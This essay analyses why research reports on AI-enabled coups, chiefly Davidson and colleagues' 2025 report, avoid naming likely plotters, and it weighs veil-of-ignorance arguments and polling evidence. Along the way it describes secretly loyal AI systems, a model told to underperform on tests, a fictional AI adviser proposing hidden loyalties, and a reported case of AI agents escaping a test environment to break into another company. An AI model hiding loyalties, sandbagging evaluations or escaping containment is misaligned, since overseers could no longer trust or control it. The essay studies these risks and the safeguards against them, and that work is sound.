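# Warning of AI-enabled power grabs without naming who would attempt them

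## What does it mean to warn of an AI power grab without naming anyone?

A coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power, usually by soldiers or people already high in government. An AI-enabled coup is one that a single person or a handful of people could carry out because advanced AI does the work for which plotters have always needed human helpers. Researchers who warn of this possibility usually write that "a small group", "a head of state" or "a company executive" might attempt it, without naming any real person, party or firm as the likely perpetrator. This practice can be called actor-neutral framing. A warning that identifies the people, parties, firms or systems its author has in mind is a named-actor account.

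The practice is easiest to study in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report that the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025. The report starts from the observation that even dictators need other people. Soldiers have to fight, civil servants have to carry out orders, a workforce has to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Very few people may need to actively join a coup. In Gabon in the 1960s, 150 soldiers were enough to overthrow a president, in Dahomey (now Benin) 60, and in Ghana in 1981 only ten. But such a small force wins only if the rest of the army stands aside. In mature democracies, soldiers mostly stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same, which is a large part of why coups there are so rare.

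Machines could do the helpers' work if they were capable and numerous enough. Davidson and colleagues worry about systems that would outperform top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, which is far beyond anything they saw in April 2025. They also roughly estimate how many such systems a company could run. If the largest AI company of 2030 commands about 10²³ computing operations a second, and an AI system needs as many as a human brain (estimates run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ a second), the company could run the equivalent of a million to ten billion human workers around the clock. The assumption that AI would be as efficient as a brain is a guess, but even a million workers would be a larger staff than any conspirator has ever had.

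Three conditions would turn such a workforce into a coup risk. The most straightforward is singular loyalty, where an AI workforce is openly built to obey one leader above the law or the institution. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's examples, a head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that new military robots obey his orders. The developers, under pressure to deliver quickly, train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first when the two conflict.

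A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve someone other than its apparent user or owner. Davidson and colleagues have in mind a system that, like a spy, would pursue its hidden master's interests flexibly, even in situations nobody had foreseen. This is more demanding than a planted trigger that makes a system misbehave on a few chosen inputs. They concede that in 2025 it was very hard to give a prominent system such a loyalty without anyone noticing, and that the deceptive systems researchers had built so far were crude and easy to catch. They expect this to change once AI systems do most of the work of building new ones, because few humans would then be watching and a disloyal system could build disloyal successors.

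Exclusive access means that a few people control AI capabilities far stronger than anyone else's. They could do damage even where neither the army nor the civil service has adopted AI, by designing weapons in secret, breaking into other people's systems, or getting much better political advice than their opponents.

### The names that do appear

The title of the report by Davidson and colleagues refers to "a small group". In the opening paragraph of the summary, they say they think the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup are leaders of frontier AI projects (the organisations that build the most capable systems), heads of state and military officials. This is role-level description, which identifies the office that creates the danger but not the person who holds it. They also rank the offices in places, putting leaders inside AI projects ahead of government officials and foreign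 adversaries for secret loyalties. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, the short version for newsletter readers, also describes offices and names no person, party, firm or country.

The full text is more specific than that, especially in its 124 footnotes. It identifies the country at the frontier of AI development as "currently the US, possibly China in future". It also names firms. Davidson and colleagues show how few organisations are in contention by noting that, as of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-level science questions. One footnote gives the months when Anthropic developed one of its Claude models and the later month when it released the model, as evidence that companies hold their best systems for a while before releasing them. Another quotes OpenAI on research models that lack the usual training to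 refuse dangerous requests.

The paper also names real people, in particular roles. It cites Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yann LeCun of Meta as forecasters, to show that industry leaders expect very capable AI fairly soon. George Washington appears because he gave up power voluntarily. Léon M'Ba and Christophe Soglo, the presidents of Gabon and Dahomey, appear because soldiers overthrew them, but the soldiers' leaders are not named. Venezuela, Hungary and Poland serve as cases of democratic backsliding, the gradual removal of checks on power by leaders who hold office lawfully, but those leaders are not named either. The paper mentions the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, in which senior American justice officials left their posts rather than dismiss a prosecutor, but does not name Richard Nixon, who gave the order. Donald Trump and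 Xi Jinping appear only in the bibliography, in the titles of other people's articles. No political party is named anywhere in the paper.

So the omission is narrower than the title suggests. Davidson and colleagues use real names when discussing forecasts, market positions, good precedents and victims, but they don't name a plotter.

Leaving out names hides less than one might think. A reader who knows that project leaders are among the people most likely to stage a coup, and which three firms had led the rankings, can identify three chief executives, all of whom appear in the footnote about forecasts. Similarly, "head of state" identifies one person once the text has given the country at the frontier and the month of publication. But Davidson and colleagues never draw the inference, and they take some trouble to block it. In their first footnote, they decline to make any claim about how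 common people who would seize power are. They add that the most plausible story begins with someone who wants much more moderate power, and that the motive might be vanity, ideology, or a sincere belief that holding back would lead to catastrophe. They are therefore neutral about intentions as well as identities. The rest of the text takes the same approach. Its safeguards bind whoever holds an office, and it appeals to a veil of ignorance, under which powerful people would choose rules without knowing which position they will hold under them.

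The report uses fictional plotters to illustrate its argument. Five of its eight short scenarios end in a coup. In two of these, a head of state seizes power. One hacks the army's robots when the legislature opposes him, and the other wins landslides with AI-designed campaigns until he can dissolve the legislature. In another, a chief executive whose monopoly the government is trying to break up has his robot workforce build an army of tiny drones. In a fourth, officers break into the AI system that advises the military and have it tell everyone that the coup has already succeeded. The report doesn't name any of these plotters or their countries.

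The exception is the fictional Dr. Nathan Reeves. In 2030 the United States gathers its AI development into a single Project Prometheus and puts Reeves in charge. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. When he begins to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon, his AI adviser, which nobody else can consult, suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. Outside testers don't detect this because the project is so far ahead of them. The military deploys the systems, and when the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. The story is included because it shows all three conditions at work. It is also the only scenario explicitly set in the United States, and the President is its victim, so readers looking for a hint about a real president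 won't find one there.

A story like this shows that the steps fit together, but it isn't evidence that anyone will take them. Davidson and colleagues call their scenarios illustrative.

### Four levels of naming

A warning can be about anyone at all, a role, a class of actors who meet some threshold, or a particular person or firm. The first three are all actor-neutral, since none contains a name, but they make quite different claims, so the distinction between naming and not naming is too coarse. Here is the danger from the Reeves story at each level. The last level uses Reeves in place of a real person, because naming one would be an accusation.

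1. *Anyone.* Someone could hide a loyalty in AI systems that an army later deploys, and use those systems to seize the state.
2. *A role.* The head of a leading AI project could do this.
3. *A threshold.* The head of any project that has fully automated its own research, and is at least four months ahead of every rival, could do this.
4. *A name.* Dr. Nathan Reeves, head of Project Prometheus, could do this.

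The "anyone" version describes only a mechanism. To defend it, an author needs to show just one workable path in which a developer hides a loyalty in an AI system, the loyalty survives testing, and armies give such systems control of real force. The evidence available in 2025 partly supports this. Researchers had built "sleeper agents", AI systems that conceal a goal until they can act on it, but the flexible kind of loyalty that the threat requires was still a projection.

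A warning that names a role adds a claim about opportunity, and its author must show that the role gives its holder means that others lack. Davidson and colleagues argue this for chief executives. A chief executive has wide authority over how the company trains its systems, can steer computing power towards favoured projects, and can demand unrestricted access on the ground that it makes the work faster. A senior employee or a foreign spy would have to get past people whom the executive can overrule. The argument does not depend on whether any actual executive wants to seize power.

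The threshold makes the warning checkable. The warning may describe nobody today and somebody next year, and an observer with the right information could tell when that changed. But the author must defend where the threshold is set. The four months in the example come from a forecast by Davidson, who gives a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research. If so, a four-month lead would be like the gap between ChatGPT and its much weaker predecessor GPT-2. By the same forecast, though, it is more likely than not that progress would be slower, and the threshold would then belong somewhere else. It may also be hard to tell who has crossed it. In April 2025, according to Davidson and colleagues, no rule required companies to disclose publicly what their internal systems could do,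 and an executive with a secretly loyal system could tell it to do badly on tests, so the threshold might miss the people it is most important to identify.

A warning that names Reeves depends on facts that no general description can include, such as who can dismiss him, whether any human researchers are left at Prometheus, and whether anyone outside the project reads the logs. The writer has to establish these facts for this one project, and they go out of date when Reeves retires. Saying that Reeves could seize power is a claim about access and missing checks, which documents might settle, while saying that he is likely to is a claim about his character or plans. In the story, Reeves seems to have no such plan when he takes the job. He forms one late, out of a fear that many decent people might share, so a careful investigation at his appointment might have found nothing to report.

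Each level picks out a smaller set than the one before (provided that Reeves's project meets the threshold), so the probability can only stay the same or fall at each step. An example with invented figures shows why the burdens differ so much. Suppose ten project leaders each have a 1% chance of attempting a coup, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or a little under 10%. That is alarmingly high for a society, yet each leader is still 99% likely not to try. Someone who believed these figures could warn about the role and refuse to accuse any of its holders without being evasive.

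This defence fails if, in the same example, nine of the ten pose no risk and the tenth poses nearly all of it. The role-level sentence would still be true, but it would cast suspicion on all ten when only one warrants it. An author who knew this and wrote only about "project leaders" would be withholding the most useful thing he knew. Whether a neutral warning is candid therefore depends on what its author has reason to believe about the individuals, which readers cannot tell from the wording alone.

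The levels also overlap. A threshold that only one firm meets in effect names that firm, and the passage on GPQA Diamond moves from a threshold (has led the rankings) to a list of names within one sentence. On this scale, Davidson and colleagues' title is at the level of anyone and their summary is at the level of roles. They come closest to thresholds where they discuss how far ahead a leading project might get. They use names when they describe the market, but not when they describe a power grab.

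### Beyond one report

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) also avoid naming anyone in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research on AI systems that companies use internally and do not release. In one scenario, an "AI company executive" and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next system. They begin to use it for their own ends, perhaps by design and perhaps through a slow drift that looks harmless at first, until they are in a position to threaten the democratic order. The report names neither the executive nor the company, though its introduction quotes Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk on how soon powerful AI will arrive. Here too, real executives appear as forecasters and a hypothetical one as the plotter. Stix and colleagues also avoid singling out countries, explaining in a footnote to the phrase "national security threats"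 that they do not mean any particular country's.

Their list of possible coup-makers, however, consists of the AI system itself, individuals with privileged access to it, and individuals with rogue access. The last two categories are defined by a person's access rather than job title, which makes them closer to a threshold than to a role. The list therefore includes a researcher with the right permissions but excludes a chief executive whose board has locked him out. Davidson and colleagues mostly set aside the AI system as a candidate, since they are concerned with people who seize power and treat AI takeover as a separate problem.

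The introduction to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the many upheavals that very rapid AI progress might bring, has the most open wording of the three. One upheaval it lists is a human takeover "by whoever controls superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. This wording doesn't specify even an office. A page later, the paper gives politicians and the chief executives of AI companies as examples of the actors with most power over the technology. It mentions them in a hopeful sentence about raising the odds that such people are responsible, competent and accountable, whereas the coup report puts much the same people at the top of its list of suspects.

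Three documents in one year look like a convention, but they are weak evidence of a wide one, because the people behind them know each other's work well. Stix and colleagues cite the Forethought report on how a coup might unfold. Davidson and colleagues thank Girish Sastry, a co-author of Stix's, for comments. They also thank William MacAskill, who co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and has written with Davidson and Hadshar on a related subject. Writers who read one another's drafts may pick up one another's phrasing, so the agreement among these three documents doesn't show whether people outside this circle, with different readers and political commitments, would also have avoided naming anyone.

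## Why do researchers leave out the names?

Researchers who read one another's drafts can pick up a habit without discussing it, so we should look for their reasons in what they have said about it. Davidson and colleagues say very little. In the main text of their report, they say that their analysis holds for one leading AI project or several, for a democracy or an autocracy, and whether or not engineers learn to make AI systems do what they intend. They don't explain there why they leave their plotters unnamed. Nor do they say that they did it to win the trust of readers from different parties, which is probably the first reason a sympathetic reader would guess.

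### What Davidson has said

Tom Davidson has come closer to giving a reason in conversation. Near the end of *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of Daniel Filan's AI safety research podcast AXRP, he says he thinks being explicit about who might do what helps people think clearly. But he finds that in many settings talk of coups sounds extreme and adversarial, as if "you're pointing fingers to individuals", when the point is that obviously nobody should be able to stage one. So he likes to speak of "system integrity" rather than preventing secret loyalties, meaning that a system does what its makers claim and nobody has tampered with it. Instead of preventing an executive coup (one carried out by a sitting head of state), he would talk about checks and balances or the rule of law.

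This is the closest thing to a stated reason, and it concerns the word "coup" in the report's title. If Davidson worries that the word sounds like an accusation even when no one is named, he presumably thinks naming someone would sound worse, though this is only a reasonable inference.

Davidson made a related remark on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked why so few people had studied power grabs by humans when so many had studied AI systems that might seize power for themselves. Davidson's main answer was that the people thinking about very advanced AI had expected it to be hard to control, and had thought a takeover by AI both more likely and worse. He added that worrying about human power grabs risks becoming polarised, with everyone pointing at specific individuals, and that this would be a great shame. He said it need not turn out that way,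 because everyone could get behind AI that maintains democracy, protects individual rights and respects the US Constitution. He was explaining why other people had avoided the subject, not how he and his co-authors had chosen their words. So although he hopes for agreement across camps, he doesn't connect that hope to the missing names.

He also names people more freely in conversation than in print. On AXRP, he argues that human soldiers act as a check on presidents, citing Donald Trump's friction with the military when Trump wanted its help against protests. He says Elon Musk has altered the instructions of Grok, his AI company's chatbot, so that it promotes political views Musk likes, and calls this "totally shameless". In his 80,000 Hours interview, he names Hugo Chávez and Viktor Orbán as elected leaders who dismantled the checks on their power, but he mentions only their countries to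 Filan. He also tells Filan that many commentators think the same is happening in the United States, but doesn't say whether he agrees.

Davidson names all four men for things he says they have already done. When he turns to future crimes, he goes back to "the president" or "a key company executive". He mentions Musk while explaining why he puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he calls "very made up". The estimate rests partly on the general claim that chief executives will probably use their influence over AI to get somewhat more power, and he cites Musk as evidence for that claim.

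Davidson does name a company once, perhaps by mistake. In describing how a plot might come to light, he imagines somebody discovering, years later, that OpenAI had trained a secret loyalty into a future model. Nobody listening would take this as an accusation against OpenAI, but in a printed report the same sentence would need a footnote explaining that it wasn't one.

Filan's question to Davidson shows how naming someone, even as an example, can sound like an accusation. He asks whether the people who run alignment research at AI companies, whose job is to make models behave as intended, wouldn't be in a very good position to plant a secret loyalty, and he gives Jan Leike of Anthropic as an example. He then says twice that Leike seems like a chill guy and that he doesn't want to cast aspersions on anyone. Davidson's answer refers only to teams' functions and doesn't depend on the name. He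 thinks the team that gives a model its personality in the last stages of training would be best placed, especially if it colluded with the team that tests for hidden goals. He recommends keeping the two teams apart so that the trainers can't teach the model to pass the tests.

*AI 2027* (2025), a related work by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, does give a reason. It is a month-by-month story about the arrival of superhuman AI, and it says it uses an invented leading American company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out an existing one. (Davidson and colleagues thank two of the story's authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, for comments on their report.) The story doesn't explain what would be wrong with singling out a company. It needs some company in the lead, and choosing a real one would have meant forecasting the winner of a close race, which the writers may not have wanted to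 do. They may equally have wanted to spare a real firm the role. Even so, the name "OpenBrain" makes most readers think of OpenAI.

### Reasons they have not given

Other reasons have to be inferred. The simplest is that the mechanism works for anyone who holds the office. Any head of state with an army of obedient robots could order them to surround the legislature. The argument therefore doesn't need names, but this doesn't explain why Davidson and colleagues give none as examples, when they include so many names elsewhere.

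Davidson's view of how plots begin strengthens this reason. When Wiblin suggested that people raised in stable democracies might not be the type to attempt a coup, Davidson replied that such thoughts may not occur to people today because a coup could not succeed. Since people sometimes leak what they are thinking, a hopeless plan can only harm the person who has it. That would change if AI made success plausible. He imagines someone who keeps trying to double his influence and discovers very late, perhaps from an AI adviser, that there is now a nearly foolproof way to take the rest. In the report, he and his co-authors also suggest that many would-be plotters are opportunists who would act only if they happened to find themselves with the means. If that is right, nobody can list the future plotters yet, so it makes sense to describe the opportunity instead.

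But people with the same title don't all have the same opportunity. Davidson and Wiblin agree that an alliance between a political faction and the company with the best AI would be in the strongest position, since the faction brings legitimacy and the company brings money and machines. Whether such an alliance is forming depends on which politicians get on with which executives, which can't be learned from a description of their jobs.

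Another reason is timing. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders find it plausible that AI will surpass human experts within five or ten years, that is, by 2030 or 2035. The president at the time of writing cannot be elected again, so on that forecast somebody else will be in office when the danger arrives, and a warning about him would have named the wrong person. This reason applies much less to chief executives, who have no fixed terms and some of whom founded their companies. Davidson also explains to 80,000 Hours that someone could plant a secret loyalty when an AI company first automates its own research, and the loyal systems might reach the army only years later. In that case, the person to worry about is whoever runs the company when it automates its research.

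Researchers may also leave out names because the people they would name haven't committed a crime. As with the ten project leaders at 1% each, an author can believe that a group is dangerous without having grounds to accuse any one member. This is the most respectable of the inferred reasons, but it doesn't apply to statements that accuse nobody, such as "this executive can change the company's models without anyone else's approval".

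The intended readers matter too. Davidson and colleagues address their recommendations mainly to AI developers and governments, which employ the people they worry about. They want companies to let outside auditors see training data and code, and to build security that holds even against their own senior executives. The companies could refuse much of this. Davidson's advice on AXRP about how to raise the subject inside a company fits this. Employees might say that obviously nobody there would attempt a power grab, and that vigilance keeps it that way. Or they might make the business case that a company should aim for a product that even people who think its staff are crooked can trust, because a government will want that assurance before it puts the product into an army. Davidson also told Wiblin that many of the safeguards can be justified without mentioning power grabs, since they also protect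 against foreign spies and corrupt insiders.

Of the inferred reasons, wanting companies to listen has the most support in what Davidson says. A less flattering motive, fear of losing access to those companies, would lead a researcher to write the same tactful sentences. Nothing in the interviews suggests this fear, but the report's wording can't rule it out.

Charity law sometimes gives research organisations a reason to avoid names, but it explains rather little here. In the United States, an organisation that is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) may not take part in a campaign for or against any candidate for public office, including by publishing statements. It may still criticise what office-holders do. Neither a president who cannot stand again nor the chief executive of an AI company is a candidate in the ordinary sense. The tax authority considers all the circumstances, though, so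 a cautious charity may avoid some criticism that the law allows, especially close to an election. In England and Wales, the Charity Commission's guidance lets a charity campaign for changes in law or policy that serve its purposes, but the charity may not support a party or candidate and must stay independent of party politics. Both sets of rules would stop a charity from telling people whom to vote for, but would let it report that a named official has removed a named safeguard. Davidson doesn't mention either set of rules on AXRP.

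Davidson does pass up an invitation to discuss whom to elect, a subject those rules would restrict. Filan suggests that the way to prevent executive coups is presumably to elect people who won't attempt them. Davidson answers that he would build a consensus, above all in the institutions that act as checks, that AI should follow the law, that it should not serve the partisan interests of those in office, and that military systems should not all report to one person. Such a consensus only makes sense if people in power can be persuaded to join it, and he and his co-authors have an argument meant to persuade them.

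### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Davidson and colleagues make it in a few sentences, in their summary and again at the start of their chapter on safeguards. Behind a veil of ignorance about who will be in a position to seize power, they write, everyone has an interest in preventing AI-enabled coups, even powerful leaders. If a broad consensus forms today, powerful actors can then keep each other in check. Written out, the argument has three premises:

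1. Leaders do not yet know which of them will be able to seize power.
2. Each would rather keep a share of power than gamble on getting all of it.
3. What they agree now will still bind whoever turns out to be able to seize power.

If all three hold, every leader has a selfish reason to support safeguards now.

The word "selfish" separates this argument from that of John Rawls, from whom the phrase "veil of ignorance" comes. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. A billionaire can do this moral exercise as well as anyone by imagining that he might have been poor. Davidson and colleagues appeal to interests, so they need leaders who really don't know their place. This puts them closer to Buchanan and Tullock, who ask in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) how self-interested people could ever agree on a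 constitution. They answer that someone choosing a rule for a long series of future decisions can't tell which side he will be on in most of them, so he has reason to want a rule he could live with from either side.

Under an ordinary constitutional rule, a person loses some votes and wins others, and over the years these average out. A successful AI-enabled coup, by contrast, might happen only once and, as Davidson and colleagues warn, last indefinitely, so nobody would get a second turn. All the uncertainty therefore has to come from not knowing who the winner will be. Once people know that, they have no reason to keep the agreement except that they made it.

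In a democracy with several competing AI companies, leaders may be fairly uncertain about who might seize power. Elsewhere, they have hardly any such uncertainty. Davidson tells AXRP that the rulers of countries such as China and Russia start from such a strong position that they have already completed half or more of the steps toward a power grab, and that it sometimes feels "a bit hopeless" to him. Davidson and colleagues accept something like this limit, since they say that their analysis of safeguards is specific to democracies, though many of its principles apply more widely.

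### The gamble in numbers

Whether a leader prefers shared power to the gamble depends on what he thinks the outcomes are worth and on how likely he is to win. Suppose, using invented figures, that shared power is worth 1 to him, living under someone else's coup is worth 0, and carrying out his own is worth 5. If his chance of winning is *p*, the gamble is worth 5*p*, so he backs the safeguard when *p* is below 20%.

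This argument holds even if a coup is not certain. Let *q* be the chance that somebody seizes power if there is no safeguard, and let *p* be the chance that our leader is that person, given that somebody does. Without the safeguard he can expect *q* × 5*p* + (1 − *q*) × 1. With a safeguard that always works he gets 1. The safeguard therefore gains him *q*(1 − 5*p*), which is positive for any *q* above zero as long as *p* is below 20%. The overall risk of a coup affects how much he cares about the safeguard, but not which side he is on.

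| Contenders | Chance of being the winner | Worth of the gamble | Backs the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, evenly matched | 10% each | 0.5 | All ten do |
| Ten, with a front-runner | 55% for the front-runner | 2.75 | No |
| | 5% for each of the others | 0.25 | All nine do |
| Three, evenly matched | 33% each | 1.67 | None do |

With ten equal contenders, the argument works and all of them support the safeguard. If one pulls ahead, he would be giving up a gamble worth 2.75 for a share worth 1, so no appeal to his interests will persuade him, even though he is the person it is most important to bind.

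I think the last row is a more serious problem for the argument as Davidson and colleagues state it. Three contenders who have no idea which of them will win can still all prefer to gamble, because a one-in-three chance is well above 20%. The argument therefore needs enough contenders as well as ignorance about who will win, and Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading AI projects to shrink.

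The table depends heavily on the payoffs. If shared power is worth *S*, losing *L* and winning *W*, the threshold is (*S* − *L*)/(*W* − *L*). If losing means prison or worse, so that *L* is −5 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 60% and the three contenders all favor the safeguard again. If winning means being able to remake the world for a cause one believes in, and *W* is 100, the threshold drops to 1% and even the ten equal contenders abandon it. Davidson's late and opportunistic plotter, who thinks he could do amazing things with AI if only the government stopped getting in the way, looks more like the second case. On the other hand, Filan argues that the heads of AI companies (he mentions Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis) seem to have comfortable lives, which they would put at risk by attempting a coup with AI that might itself turn out to be disloyal. His point is about misaligned AI,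 but it applies here too, because that risk makes the gamble worth less.

The size of *q* matters once safeguards have drawbacks. With ten equal contenders and Davidson's made-up 10%, each contender gains 0.1 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.05, from a perfect safeguard, so none of them will accept one whose drawbacks exceed a twentieth of the value of shared power. When Wiblin asked for a percentage, Davidson would say only that he wasn't confident the risk was below 1%. At 1%, the gain falls to 0.005. Behind the veil, everyone may want the safeguard only slightly, which is a reason to take seriously Davidson and colleagues' repeated calls for security measures that don't slow researchers down.

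### What can be done about a front-runner

One reply is to act early, while the chances are still roughly equal. Davidson and colleagues want safeguards in place by the time AI can give real help to a coup, and say that preparation has to start today. But an early agreement helps only as far as it can bind people later, and they concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. They answer that a government can't alter a supplier's terms of service on its own, and that removing transparency rules or shared decision-making would hurt other powerful people, who would resist. They add that an efficient safeguard gives a leader fewer excuses to remove it.

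On AXRP, Davidson suggests that companies could deposit a copy of every model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, in a secure place outside their control. A digital fingerprint would show that the copy matches the system in use. An executive who planted a secret loyalty in a model could then never destroy the evidence, and testers with better methods might find it five years later. A company can make this kind of promise while it is one of ten contenders and cannot easily take it back once it is ahead.

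Binding the future has a drawback, as Filan points out in the same conversation. The United States exists because some British subjects broke the law, and AI systems trained to uphold the law of the time might have prevented that. Davidson grants that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much. Acting early also means acting with less knowledge. Davidson and colleagues admit to "significant uncertainty" about which rules would work best, and if people agree on a rule because they can't tell whom it will hurt, they may also be unable to foresee its effects.

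The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule examines this trade-off in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (2001), which discusses rules that make decision-makers behave less selfishly by leaving them unsure who will gain or lose from their decisions. One way is to delay a decision's effect. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, for example, a law changing congressional pay takes effect only after the next House election, so members who vote for a raise can't be certain of receiving it. The drawback, according to Vermeule, is that people who don't know how a decision will affect them may also know less about its merits and put less energy into making it.

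Delaying when a rule takes effect could restore some uncertainty about whom it would restrain, even after a front-runner has appeared. Suppose Congress had passed a law in 2025 forbidding any one person to command enough military AI for a coup, with effect from January 2033. The president of 2025 would have had no personal stake in it, and neither party could have known whose president it would restrain. But if AI surpasses human experts in 2030, at the early end of the forecast, the law leaves three years uncovered, and it might be most needed in those years. Delay also creates little uncertainty for chief executives, who may well expect to hold the same job in 2033.

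The remaining reply is to stop asking for unanimity and rely on those who are likely to lose. With these payoffs, only contenders with more than a 20% chance of winning have a selfish reason to oppose a safeguard, and there can be at most four of them because the chances add up to 100%. Legislators, judges, soldiers, most employees of AI companies and nearly all citizens have practically no chance of winning, so they can see where their interest lies without a veil. Wiblin applies this even to China, where he says the top thousand people in the Communist Party might well oppose controls that let a handful of leaders do without them. Davidson agrees, and says he favours broad transparency for this reason, since the likely losers have to know that they are losing.

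They also need a way to resist. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing information about AI capabilities with legislators from all major parties, and giving auditors and oversight bodies access to the strongest systems. On AXRP, Davidson suggests having one company's AI steer a military robot while a rival company's AI can switch it off. Without such measures, nine contenders with a 5% chance each may all want the safeguard but be unable to stop the tenth from removing it.

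Davidson and colleagues don't discuss how naming the likely winner would lift the veil. The person named probably knew his chances already, so he learns little, but his supporters may now see the safeguard as a measure against their side, which makes an agreement that needs everyone's consent harder to reach. The other contenders, however, gain more reason to support the safeguard. In the example with ten contenders and a 10% risk of a coup, someone who discovers that his chance is 5% and not 10% gains 0.075 from the safeguard instead of 0.05, so he should be willing to give up 50% more for it. The veil argument therefore favours silence if the safeguards need the front-runner's consent, but may favour naming him if a coalition of the others is strong enough to impose them.

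## Does staying neutral make a warning more credible across parties?

An experiment could test whether naming the likely winner turns his supporters against a safeguard. Researchers could write one warning of an AI-enabled coup and randomly give readers a version that blames "a small group", one that blames "the president", or one that names a particular politician or chief executive. They could then compare how much voters of each party believe each version. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Several organisations have tested messages about AI on the public, and some report results by party or ideology, but none is known to have tested versions of a message that differ only in whom they blame.

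The available evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from tests of other messages about AI and from experiments on how taking political sides affects scientists' credibility. It gives fairly good grounds for leaving out politicians' names when a writer needs both parties to listen, but much weaker grounds for leaving out company names.

### Messages about AI

The closest thing to a direct test is a series of focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how each passage struck them. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script told listeners to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them.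 Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the second round, Engagious took the three men out of the script and told the story of how OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and, in July, broken into the systems of a company called Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in the first round now seemed plausible. The dangers in the script included people using AI to gain control over others.

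The first script cited Musk, Altman and Amodei as witnesses, not as suspects, so this result doesn't show that leaving out names helps. The script that worked better described one company's systems attacking another company. If anything, the comparison suggests that a specific, documented event works better than an appeal to authority. Even that is uncertain, because Engagious also changed other things between the rounds. The second script admitted that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, and it complained that AI is dehumanising instead of that it makes people dumber. Focus groups are also small, so the gap between liberals and conservatives may not hold in the wider population.

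Engagious also found in the first round that participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. So voters may accept a safeguard without believing the warning that comes with it, in which case the wording of the warning matters less.

Polling on safeguards shows similar agreement. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June, in which 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Given a choice between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose the standards. The sample included only about 339 Republicans, so gaps of five points could be chance. Neither question mentioned a culprit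 or a coup. The results show that proposals can win support from both parties without naming a culprit, but the survey had no version that named one for comparison.

The larger partisan gaps in the poll depended on the type of safeguard. Republicans were 11 points more likely than Democrats to support export controls on AI, while Democrats were six points more likely to want the government rather than companies to lead on safety standards. A proposal can therefore appeal more to one party even when it names no one.

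The subject of a warning matters too. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They think this is partly because people have trouble engaging with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. An AI-enabled coup is somewhat unfamiliar in the same way, and a familiar name would make it easier to grasp. Naming a suspect might therefore win a warning more attention even while it loses the trust of that suspect's supporters. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a larger project with 8,255 participants, also compared ways of talking about AI. It gives metaphors, values and issue frames as examples of the strategies its researchers considered, and none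 of these involves changing the suspect.

### Scientists who take sides

Research on scientists bears more directly on trust. In October 2020, the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, measured how the endorsement affected the journal's reputation. In summer 2021, Zhang randomly assigned half of 4,260 American adults to read a summary of the endorsement, which criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic and said Biden would do better. The other half read about the journal's new visual design.

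Reading about the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and their trust in its impartiality by 0.63. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average. By a common rule of thumb, a shift of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.) Biden supporters' trust in the journal's knowledge rose by only 0.11, and their trust in its impartiality did not clearly change. In an audience split evenly between the two groups, average trust in the journal's knowledge would fall by about 0.37.

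The loss of trust also affected what people chose to read. Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. About 37% of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for *Nature*'s articles, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. Reading about it also slightly lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general. The journal gained almost nothing in return, since the endorsement did not measurably change anyone's opinion of how Biden or Trump would have handled the pandemic.

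An organisation with a reputation for neutrality may have the most trust to lose. Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely that *Nature* would endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust in it as those who were already sure that it had. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a research institute that suddenly accused a president would lose more trust among his supporters than a campaign group that had been attacking him for years.

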